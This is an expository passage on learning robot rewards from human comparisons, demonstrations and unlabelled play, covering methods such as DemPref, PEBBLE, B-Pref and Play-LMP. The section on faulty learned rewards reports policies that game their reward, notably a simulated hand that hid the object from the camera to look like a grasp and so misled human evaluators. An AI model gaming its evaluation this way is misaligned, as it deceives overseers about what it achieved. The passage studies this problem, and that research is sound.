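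The demonstration itself made a much larger difference. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, DemPref was as accurate as learning without a demonstration was after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a simulated Fetch task. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the Fetch task, three gave worse results than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations' lower quality. Poor demonstrations can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

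They also tested DemPref with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot. The arm had to stay low and avoid a block on its way to a goal. Each participant taught the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation with the learned reward and ran it on the physical robot in a layout not used in training.

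Participants judged that the robot taught with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref again. The robot that learned from demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block was closer to the robot than in training, avoiding it outweighed reaching the goal. Bıyık and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would fix this. The study shows that comparisons can compensate for clumsy demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence against demonstrations from someone who can steer the arm well.

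The participants did not find DemPref easier to use. The program needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds to answer one. A method that halves the number of questions can still cost a person more time if they have to sit and wait for each question. (This test used volume removal, and one participant complained that it was hard to tell what the questions were about.)

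### Rewards with a peak in the middle

A weighted sum can only express that more of a feature is better or that less is better. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem with a version of mini-golf. A Fetch robot hit a ball towards eight targets, to which each participant had assigned different scores. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the reward's two features. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it can never make a target in the middle the best one.

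The study replaced the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the reward of a shot from the rewards of similar shots. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which the program needs to calculate information gain. Ten people each answered 15 chosen questions for the Gaussian process, 15 chosen questions for a weighted sum, and 15 random questions for a Gaussian process. Five more random questions served as a test.

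Ten people answered five test questions each. The Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 37 of these 50 answers correctly (74%), and each alternative predicted 31 (62%). The difference is statistically significant, but it is only six answers. The participants' ratings of the shot that each method ranked highest are more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 9, they averaged 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 for the one with random questions and 3.4 for the weighted sum. Both the more flexible reward and the choice of questions therefore seem to matter.

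In simulation, the weighted-sum model learned faster when the true reward was itself a weighted sum, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Gaussian processes become slow to compute with many features, so someone still has to reduce the robot's motion to a few numbers. Bıyık and colleagues note that using the raw trajectory instead would usually be unrealistic.

Some useful jobs may require learning only a few numbers. Researchers have used pairwise comparisons to tune the gait of exoskeletons, which are wearable motorised frames. Comparisons seem well suited to this because the wearer can feel which of two gaits is more comfortable but may not be able to demonstrate either.

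### What the features leave out

A robot can learn something useful from 15 well-chosen comparisons, but only about features an engineer has already thought of. Suppose the mug task has features for height and clearance but none for the laptop, and two paths differ only in whether they pass over the laptop. The program predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either path, whatever the weights. Asking the person to compare them therefore has zero information gain, so a program that chooses questions by information gain would not favor this one.

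Worse, the person's answers to other questions may mislead the program. If the lower of two paths crosses the laptop, the person will pick the higher one, and the program will conclude that keeping the mug low isn't very important. More questions of this kind would only make it more confident in the wrong weights. An engineer can read and question a short list of weights, but the laptop isn't on that list either.

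### Reusing the robot's experience: PEBBLE

A neural reward model can learn its own features from the robot's observations, which is the main reason to use one even though it needs more comparisons. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed two sources of waste in the 2017 method.

The first was the questions about an untrained policy, since there is little to prefer between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. PEBBLE begins with a period of *unsupervised exploration*, in which the robot practises without any feedback from a person. It receives a temporary reward for getting into situations unlike those it has already stored:

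exploration reward = log (distance to the k-th nearest stored situation)

The robot earns little reward for a posture it has been in many times, because close neighbours are already stored, and more for a new posture that is far from the stored ones. After 10,000 steps, it has a more varied set of movements to show a person.

The second was that the robot discarded its experience. The 2017 study used *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done. *Off-policy* algorithms store old experience and reuse it, so they need less practice. But each step is stored with its reward, and the reward model keeps changing. A step that earned a high reward an hour ago may deserve a low one now, and a policy that learns from both is being trained towards inconsistent goals.

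PEBBLE solves this by *relabelling*. Whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the reward of every stored step. The robot doesn't have to move for this, and nobody has to answer another question. After the exploration phase, training repeats the following steps:

1. The program selects pairs of segments from the store, and the teacher compares them.
2. It refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, using the same loss as in 2017.
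3. It relabels the entire store with the new reward model.
4. The policy practises and learns from both new and old experience until the next round of questions.

On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, relabelling improved the results substantially, and exploration improved them further. Lee and colleagues also added the exploration phase to the 2017 method, which improved its results on Quadruped and on the two-legged Walker.

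### How many comparisons, and who answered them

In three simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as its underlying reinforcement learning algorithm did when trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Measuring each method against its own algorithm is fairer than comparing the two directly, because PEBBLE also uses a more efficient form of reinforcement learning.

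PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, but these took far more comparisons. Closing a drawer, opening a window or a door, and pressing a button each took between 2,500 and 10,000. Opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole took 25,000 and 50,000. A synthetic teacher gave all these answers. At the contractors' pace, a person would need between one and two hours for 1,400 comparisons, but 42 to 69 hours for 50,000. Writing a reward formula by trial and error would probably be quicker than that.

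The robot also still needs a lot of experience. For Quadruped, the program presented 70 comparisons every 20,000 steps, so it reached the last of the 1,400 after roughly 400,000 steps. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need 11 hours to do that. At the settings for the hardest arm tasks, 50,000 comparisons would be spread over about 1.9 million steps, or 52 hours. This is feasible for a laboratory but not for someone who wants to teach a robot at home.

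The trials with human teachers needed many fewer comparisons. A cart learned to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, Quadruped learned to wave a front leg with 200, and the one-legged Hopper learned a backflip with 50. The backflip had taken 900 in 2017. Each task took at most an hour of human time. The same approach could teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning the other way.

In another trial, Walker earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, using a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward formula. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs. The formula did not account for this difference, which a person notices at a glance, so human feedback can be useful even when a formula is available.

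These results are encouraging, but the human teachers were the researchers, who knew what kind of clips the program needed compared. The new behaviours also had no formula for success, so nobody can say how close the backflip was to the best possible one, whereas in the synthetic tests PEBBLE had to match a known standard. The figures of 50 and 50,000 comparisons therefore measure different things, and we can't infer from either how many a stranger would need to teach a robot arm to open a drawer.

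### Teachers that make mistakes

Synthetic teachers are convenient because they answer instantly and never disagree with the true reward, but real people do both more slowly and less reliably. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of synthetic teachers with human-like faults. They start from a perfect teacher and change one thing at a time:

- The *noisy* teacher follows the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, so it errs most often when two clips are about equally good.
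- The *mistaken* teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The *short-sighted* teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Each step counts for 90% of the one after it, so a step ten steps before the end counts for only 35% of the last one.
- The *skipping* teacher declines to answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- The *undecided* teacher calls a tie when the difference in reward is small.

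The benchmark tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs for each result. PEBBLE did better in most cases, but both methods often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, which give wrong answers at random. If a method fails when one answer in ten is wrong, any label count in the previous section that it achieved with a perfect teacher isn't a reliable guide to how many labels a person would have to give.

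Christiano and colleagues had tried to protect the reward model by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Lee and colleagues tested a similar correction, which trains the model to assign each answer a probability of 95% instead of 100%. It hardly helped, though they tested it only on Walker, with 500 comparisons and the mistaken teacher, whose errors are the kind the correction was meant for.

Ties and skipped questions, by contrast, did no harm. On Quadruped, the undecided and skipping teachers were even more useful than the perfect teacher, which always had to pick a winner. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips records which one is better but not how small the difference is. Interfaces should therefore let people answer "about the same" or "can't tell", as the 2017 one did. An "about equal" option also helped in the weighted-sum studies, where it reduced the number of wrong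 answers.

The benchmark also provides a check on the theory of question selection. PEBBLE's usual rule picks pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50. *Asking Easy Questions* implies that this rule is flawed, because it can't distinguish an informative question from a tie. On Quadruped, rules based on the model's uncertainty did produce more ties than other rules, but they also led to better walking than random questions.

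One possible reason is that a neural reward model early in training is often uncertain about clips that a person would find easy to compare, so uncertainty is a better guide to choosing questions than it would be for a weighted sum whose weights are nearly learned. The teacher in that test also reported ties, whereas a tired person might guess. The advantage was limited to harder tasks. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, choosing questions by uncertainty did not help on Walker or Cheetah and helped little on the easier arm tasks.

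The timing of questions mattered less. *B-Pref* compared asking questions at a constant rate with asking more of them early or more of them late, and found that neither helped much in most tasks. This is consistent with the endless rally in Pong, because all three schedules kept asking questions as the policy improved.

The benchmark teachers' faults are still simpler than human ones. Each teacher has only one, and the mistaken teacher's errors are independent, so more answers can average them out. But a person who can't see how hard a robot is pressing will make the same mistake every time. *B-Pref* also gives the learner exact measurements of joints and positions instead of camera images, and doesn't test whether a learned reward still works in a new environment. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy comparisons, takes its definitions of the perfect, undecided and mistaken teachers from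 the earlier benchmark work, so its tests share some of these simplifications.

### Doing without the reward model or the person

A reward model isn't strictly necessary for learning from comparisons. In *direct preference training*, the policy takes its place in the noisy-choice formula. A policy assigns a probability to each action it might take, so the program can add up the logarithms of those probabilities over the actions in each clip. If the sums are L₁ and L₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

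P(1 preferred) = exp(α · L₁) / (exp(α · L₁) + exp(α · L₂))

The constant α sets how strongly a difference in the sums affects the prediction. With α = 1, sums of −3 and −2 give a probability of 0.27 that the person prefers the first clip. If the person does prefer it, training makes its actions more probable relative to those in the second. The sums measure how good each action is compared with the alternatives in the same situation, not a reward for the situation itself.

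Training a policy directly on comparisons turns policy learning into ordinary supervised learning. If the clips already exist, the robot doesn't have to practise, which avoids wear and the risk of accidents during training. However, the comparisons cover only recorded behaviour. In PEBBLE, a few hundred answers produce a reward model that can score hundreds of thousands of further steps. A directly trained policy has no such model, so it gets no feedback when it reaches a situation that isn't in the recordings.

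Another way to save human time is to have a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, answer the comparisons. The program gives it a description of the task and pictures from two clips, and asks which is closer to the goal. Making 50,000 comparisons then mainly takes computation. But someone still has to put the goal into words, as Christiano and colleagues did for their contractors, and the answers have to be accurate enough. The results with the mistaken teacher suggest that even 90% accuracy may be too low for methods like PEBBLE. A model that misjudges depth, for example, could be wrong about every clip of a sham grasp like the one OpenAI described, and asking it more questions would not correct the error.

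## When the learned reward is wrong

People who answered every question honestly still mistook a simulated hand hovering between the camera and the object for one that was grasping it. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but ordinary training is enough to produce one. Suppose that early on, one clip shows the hand far from the object and another happens to show it in front of the object. The second clip looks more like a grasp, so the person picks it. From this answer, the reward model learns to give more reward when the hand blocks the camera's view of the object. The policy then learns to put the hand there more often, so more of the later clips show it there, and people keep picking them. A real grasp looks no better on the screen and is harder to carry out.

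This reward model correctly predicts how people will judge the video, so more comparisons would only confirm its predictions. The white lines worked because they helped people see depth in the video.

### Right answers, wrong behaviour

A reward model can also go wrong when the teacher sees everything and makes no mistakes. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated tasks, with a synthetic teacher that compared trajectories by their true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoon with pieces of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

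The researchers took a well-trained policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, producing recordings that ranged from skilled to useless. They paired each of 324 recordings with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and fitted a reward model to these. They then checked the model on 1,770 comparisons between other recordings and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

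| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The low success rates came from the learned rewards, not from a weak learning algorithm. These rewards scored the failing policies above the good ones. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, where the reward model predicts comparisons well but a policy that optimises it behaves badly.

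A simplified example shows how the Feeding failure can arise. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approaches from in front of the face. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres, with −20 in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +15 behind it. A correct reward would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. A reward model that uses d itself matches the correct reward everywhere in front of the mouth, giving −20 at 20 cm and −5 at 5 cm, so comparing approaches from the front cannot distinguish the two. At 15 cm past the mouth, however, the correct reward is −15 and the learned one is +15. The best policy under the learned reward therefore pushes the spoon towards the person's head and on behind it.

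The check on other recordings misses this because those recordings also show approaches from the front. But reinforcement learning searches for high reward anywhere the robot can go, so it tends to find the places where the reward model's estimates are too high.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. In Reacher, success rose only from 4% to 10%, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. The problem seems worse when the reward depends on a combination of several measurements.

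### Distractions, noise and larger networks

In Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. The true reward depends only on distance to the target and motor effort, but the reward model also received *distractors*, measurements irrelevant to the task, such as joint speeds. In the recordings, higher joint speeds were weakly correlated with higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning moved the joints far faster than in the recordings, so it earned a large reward from the model.

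Performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number of distractor measurements the researchers removed. But someone has to know which measurements to remove, which is part of the work of writing a reward by hand. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading measurement was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

Even a few errors by the teacher made things worse. In one test, a teacher that followed the noisy-choice formula got fewer than 3% of comparisons wrong, yet adding more of its comparisons seemed to harm the policy. Prediction accuracy did not reveal the harm, since some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

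A teacher that skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor also produced far worse policies than the perfect teacher, although skipping did no harm in *B-Pref*. This may be because the comparisons in *B-Pref* came from the policy as it learned. If all the comparisons come from old recordings, skipping the poor pairs leaves the reward model with little evidence about bad behaviour.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. Only Feeding, the task with the most comparisons, improved steadily as the reward model grew. In one test, the researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller one in the recorded situations (0.21 against 0.23), but further away in the situations that the new policy reached (0.71 against 0.60).

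Another experiment reversed the gripper problem: the teacher could see something that the reward model could not. In Feeding, the teacher's answers depended on where the food ended up, but the reward model received no measurements of the food. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model received the food measurements, the success rate was 97.3%. That is much higher than in the main test, so the exact figures depend heavily on the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, because spilling reduced its reward and so it could learn to keep the spoon level.

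The learned reward failed on the Itch Scratching task even with perfect answers, no distractors and all the relevant measurements. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model did not learn this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a signal that directly indicated a scratch, but writing that signal requires an engineer to specify most of the task.

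A program gave all of these answers, and the main results average only three training runs. The results show that reward misidentification can happen without human error, but not how often it happens when people give the answers.

### Asking more questions, or asking why

Continued questioning prevented the endless rally in Pong, but it didn't fix the problem when Tien and colleagues tried it for 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, had the teacher compare them with one another and with the old recordings, and trained the reward model and the policy further. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed poorly.

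This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 study, in which 700 comparisons spread over training were nearly enough to match the true reward in Reacher. In a test they call preliminary, Tien and colleagues started with a policy already trained on a faulty reward and compared whole trajectories, whereas Christiano and colleagues started from scratch and used short clips, which make it easier to tell which moment was bad. Continued feedback is probably still worth having, but it is not guaranteed to correct a faulty reward.

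They also tried to keep the policy close to the recordings by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar situations. A separate network estimated how unfamiliar each situation was. The policy learned to exploit that network's errors too, and the results got worse.

A person could also explain their choice. If someone always picks a large red box over a small blue one, the robot can't tell whether size or colour matters, and may later choose a small red box over a large blue one even if size is what matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a stated reason to each comparison and reports that this makes such confusion significantly less common. However, giving a reason takes longer than just choosing, and people have to know why they made the choice.

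### Training a new policy on a finished reward

The 2017 method keeps correcting the reward model while the policy learns, so the reward model only has to be right about situations this particular policy gets into. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is right in general.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. This *retraining test* matters to anyone who wants to reuse a reward with a better learning algorithm or a different network. In HalfCheetah, they varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of questions, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each model.

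With more training, the original policies improved but the new ones got worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a policy that improves quickly produces mostly clips of good running, leaving the reward model with few examples of the transition from bad to good. A new policy starts by moving at random, so it needs guidance through that transition.

Another failure occurred in a small grid world with two rooms connected by a doorway, where the robot earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes assigned high rewards to places in it. Some new policies pursued those rewards and earned almost none of the true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. The five models made different errors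 in the outer room, so the averaged rewards there were lower. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or five, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed the benefit.

Both environments are simple, the teacher was synthetic, and extra practice did not cause the same problem in the grid world, so it's unclear how widely either explanation applies. But the problem also occurs with rewards inferred from demonstrations rather than comparisons. *EvIL* (2024) found that training from scratch on these rewards consistently failed to produce optimal policies, even in the environment where the demonstrations took place. This weakens the argument from the first section that a learned reward will carry over to a table of a different height.

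### What people judge when they compare clips

The noisy-choice formula can introduce errors of its own. The 2017 method assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward, R.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure *regret*. Let V be the highest total reward the robot can still expect to collect from a given situation. If actions have predictable results, then:

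regret = V(start of clip) − [R + V(end of clip)]

In the noisy-choice formula, −regret takes the place of R:

P(1 preferred) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

One of their examples compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car is heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If a scrape loses 1 point, a crash loses 10 and nothing else counts, the summed rewards are 0 and −1. The standard formula then gives a 73% probability that a person prefers the first clip. But the first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10, because the car started out safe and now can't avoid losing 10 points. The second clip's regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because the car could not have done better than a scrape. The regret formula therefore makes it almost certain that a person prefers the second clip.

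When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues replace the formula with a sum over the actions in the clip:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Because Q is an expectation, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Whether people compare behavior by summed reward or by regret affects what their comparisons can reveal. Suppose a robot can stay safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss loses 10 points. A person who judges outcomes by summed reward without error will always rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether a win is worth 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10, so these rankings don't show whether the robot should take it.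 Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't.

To find out which formula better describes people's choices, the researchers recruited participants online to compare short clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and received a small penalty for each move. Participants first learned these rules, with points shown as dollars. After removing anyone who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

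The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means the summed-reward and regret formulas typically assigned probabilities of 54% and 57% to the answers people chose. Regret describes people's answers better, but most of the variation in them remains unexplained. Both formulas led to near-optimal driving when there were enough comparisons, but regret succeeded more often when there were few.

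The evidence comes from a grid world in which people knew the reward in advance, whereas someone teaching a physical robot has no list of reward values. Regret is also harder to use, because the program has to estimate the best possible outcome under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this for reward functions that are weighted sums of features. The regret formula also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when the robot's body is unfamiliar to them.

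*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people do judge by regret, a program that uses the standard formula learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and then treats this as if it were the reward. Direct preference training, described in the previous section, avoids this mistake because it scores actions against their alternatives from the start.

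### Scoring a reward function before using it

Retraining tests are expensive because each one requires a full training run. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, needs no training. A person compares a set of trajectories, and a program checks how often the reward function ranks them the same way:

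coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + T₁)(A + D + T₂))

A is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and T₂ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes once averages 4 points, so the function ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the function ranks the other five pairs as people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

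In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty creature from the first section. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more reliable than a person's ranking would be.

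In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match one person's choices between pairs of clips. All eleven saw the returns their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. These averages are very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Those who saw the coefficient reported a lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

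The same study turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models. With this loss, an answer that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence on training, which serves the same purpose as assuming that some answers are random. Using comparisons from one person, 70% of landings succeeded with this loss and 50% with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

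The study also trained neural reward models on ratings from six or seven people, converting each person's ratings into thousands of comparisons. In Hopper, new policies trained on these rewards scored 1,011 with the new loss and 991 with the old one, far below the 2,540 scored by policies trained on the true reward.

A high coefficient does not prove that a reward is good. The Feeding model predicted 97.6% of comparisons, which would give it a coefficient of about 0.95 on the same pairs, assuming no ties, but the policy trained with it moved the spoon behind the person's head. The coefficient can reveal a fault only if it appears in the trajectories people compare. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend including very different behaviours, for example from policies partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

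For a feeding robot, someone would have to think of including a trajectory in which the spoon goes past the mouth. A retraining test, preferably run in a simulator, can produce that trajectory without anyone thinking of it first.

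## Learning from unlabelled play: Lynch et al. 2019

Most of the methods so far learn a reward, and a policy that optimises a learned reward can exploit errors in that reward. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) used no reward. A person operated a simulated robot arm for a few hours with no assigned task, and a program turned the recording into training examples without anyone labelling it or marking where particular tasks occurred. The resulting policy could carry out 18 tasks.

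### What counts as play

*Play data* is unlabelled recordings of a person operating the robot freely. In this study, the operator used a virtual-reality interface to interact with every object in the scene in as many ways as they could think of. In one stretch, the operator picked up a block, pushed it around, used it to slide a door to the left, dropped it inside a cabinet and then dropped it off the table.

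Lynch and colleagues take their idea of play from Burghardt, who reviewed definitions from several disciplines. Someone playing acts out of curiosity or boredom, cares more about the activity than its result, and repeats actions but varies them. For example, a person who has opened a door ten times by the top of its handle is likely to try the bottom.

A demonstration, by contrast, records one task. Someone has to decide in advance which tasks matter, set up the scene, mark where each attempt starts and ends, and put everything back afterwards. Gripping a drawer handle from below instead of from above may require new demonstrations. Moving between tasks may require them too, since a robot that has to open a drawer, put something in and close it must get from the end of one task to the start of the next. With 18 tasks, there are 306 such transitions. A play session contains many of them because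 the recording doesn't stop between activities.

Random motion takes even less human effort than play because it needs no operator, but it rarely leads to anything complicated. Lynch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an arm moved at random in a bin of objects and learned mostly to push and drag them. The researchers had to script grasps to make them happen more often, and every further skill would need its own script. A human operator, by contrast, already knows that drawers open and blocks can be picked up. In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) compared play with random motion on a physical robot hand holding a cube. Random joint movements never brought the cube close to the target orientation. A policy that imitated human play, with no information about the target, came within 0.6 radians (34 degrees) of it in 38% of trials, though the researchers call their hardware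 results provisional.

To measure how varied play is, Lynch and colleagues described the positions of the block, door, drawer and buttons with 11 numbers, divided the range of each number into 10 intervals, and counted the different combinations in a recording. Ninety minutes of play contained 4.2 times as many combinations as 90 minutes of demonstrations, and play contained 14.4 times as many as random motion. The count treats all combinations alike, so a block tumbling off the table may add more to it than a block going into a drawer.

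### Using the last state as the goal

Any piece of a recording shows how the robot got from the first state in it to the last. The program can therefore treat the last state as the goal, even if the operator had no such goal in mind. This step is called *goal relabelling*. (PEBBLE's relabelling replaced outdated rewards, whereas this one supplies a goal where there was none.)

Suppose the program picks a window of 32 steps from the middle of the recording. At 30 steps per second, the window lasts about one second. At the first step the drawer is closed and the gripper is around its handle, and at the last step the drawer is open by 6 cm. The program turns this into a training example with three parts:

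- The starting state consists of 19 numbers: eight for the arm and gripper, six for the block's position and orientation, and one each for the door, the drawer and the three buttons.
- The goal is the state at the end of the window, with the drawer open by 6 cm.
- The targets are the operator's 32 actions, each of which consists of eight numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and fingers.

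At each step, the policy receives the current state and the goal, and training makes the operator's action at that step more probable. A policy that takes a goal as an input is *goal-conditioned*. Lynch and colleagues call their simplest version Play-GCBC, short for play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioural cloning. For a 32-step window, it minimises

loss = −(1/32) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where π(aₜ | sₜ, g) is the probability that the policy assigns to the operator's action aₜ in state sₜ when the goal is g. If this probability is 0.5 at every step, the loss is 0.69. If it rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

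Each window can start one step after the previous one, and windows can differ in length. Seven hours of play contain about 756,000 steps, so a single recording provides an enormous number of examples. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), a follow-up that added play generated by the robot itself, refers to millions of examples. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, though, so a million of them contain far less information than a million separate demonstrations would.

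Nobody has to remove the operator's mistakes either. If the operator reaches for the handle and misses, the window is a poor example of opening a drawer, but it still correctly shows how to move the gripper to where it ended up. However, the policy also learns from detours and clumsy movements, because the program cannot separate efficient routes from wasteful ones.

### When several routes lead to the same goal

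The variety of play makes it hard to imitate. Suppose an upright block stands between the gripper and a button. In half of the windows the operator went around it 5 cm to the left, and in the other half 5 cm to the right. A network trained to minimise the squared error will predict the average, 0 cm, and drive the gripper straight into the block. *Physical AI* gives the example of a cup that people pick up by the handle or by the rim; a grasp halfway between the two may not hold the cup.

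In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. A network that predicted a single sequence of actions followed an average of the routes, which was not a valid route, and never succeeded. It also failed every time on a physical surgical robot after training on two ways of grasping tissue. Another network used only one of the two ways and succeeded 85% of the time. So a policy can complete a task without representing every route, as long as it doesn't average them.

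Play-GCBC has some protection against averaging because it outputs probabilities for a range of actions. It can assign high probability to both left and right and low probability to straight ahead. But it has no explicit way to commit to one route, so it might go left at one step and right at the next.

### Play-LMP and the latent plan

Lynch and colleagues' main method, Play-LMP (play-supervised latent motor plans), gives the policy an additional input that indicates which route to take. This *latent plan*, z, is a list of numbers. "Latent" means that the plan does not appear in the recording, and its numbers acquire a meaning only through training. Three networks learn together:

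1. The *plan recognition* network reads the whole window, including the route the operator took. It outputs a mean and a spread for each number in z, which together describe the plans that fit this window.
2. The *plan proposal* network reads only the first state and the goal, and also outputs a mean and a spread for each number. It has to allow for every route the operator might have taken between the two.
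3. The policy receives the current state, the goal and one plan drawn at random from the recognition network's output. It then predicts the operator's actions.

The loss has two parts:

loss = −(1/32) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g, z) + β · KL(recognition ‖ proposal)

The first part is Play-GCBC's loss with the plan z as an extra input. It falls when z contains information about the route, because this makes the operator's actions easier to predict. The second part, weighted by the constant β, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two networks' output distributions. It is zero when the distributions are the same and large when the proposal network gives little probability to the plans that the recognition network found.

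Suppose z is a single number, and the recognition network's distribution has a mean of −1 for routes to the left and +1 for routes to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. If the proposal network covers only the left routes, with the same mean and standard deviation, the divergence is 0 for windows that go left and 8 for windows that go right, or 4 on average if both are equally common. If its distribution instead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.12, the divergence is about 0.8 for both. Training therefore favours the broader proposal, which includes both routes.

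But the most probable plan under that broad proposal is 0, halfway between the two routes, where the policy has had little training. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that a single bell curve may be too simple to describe the possible plans.

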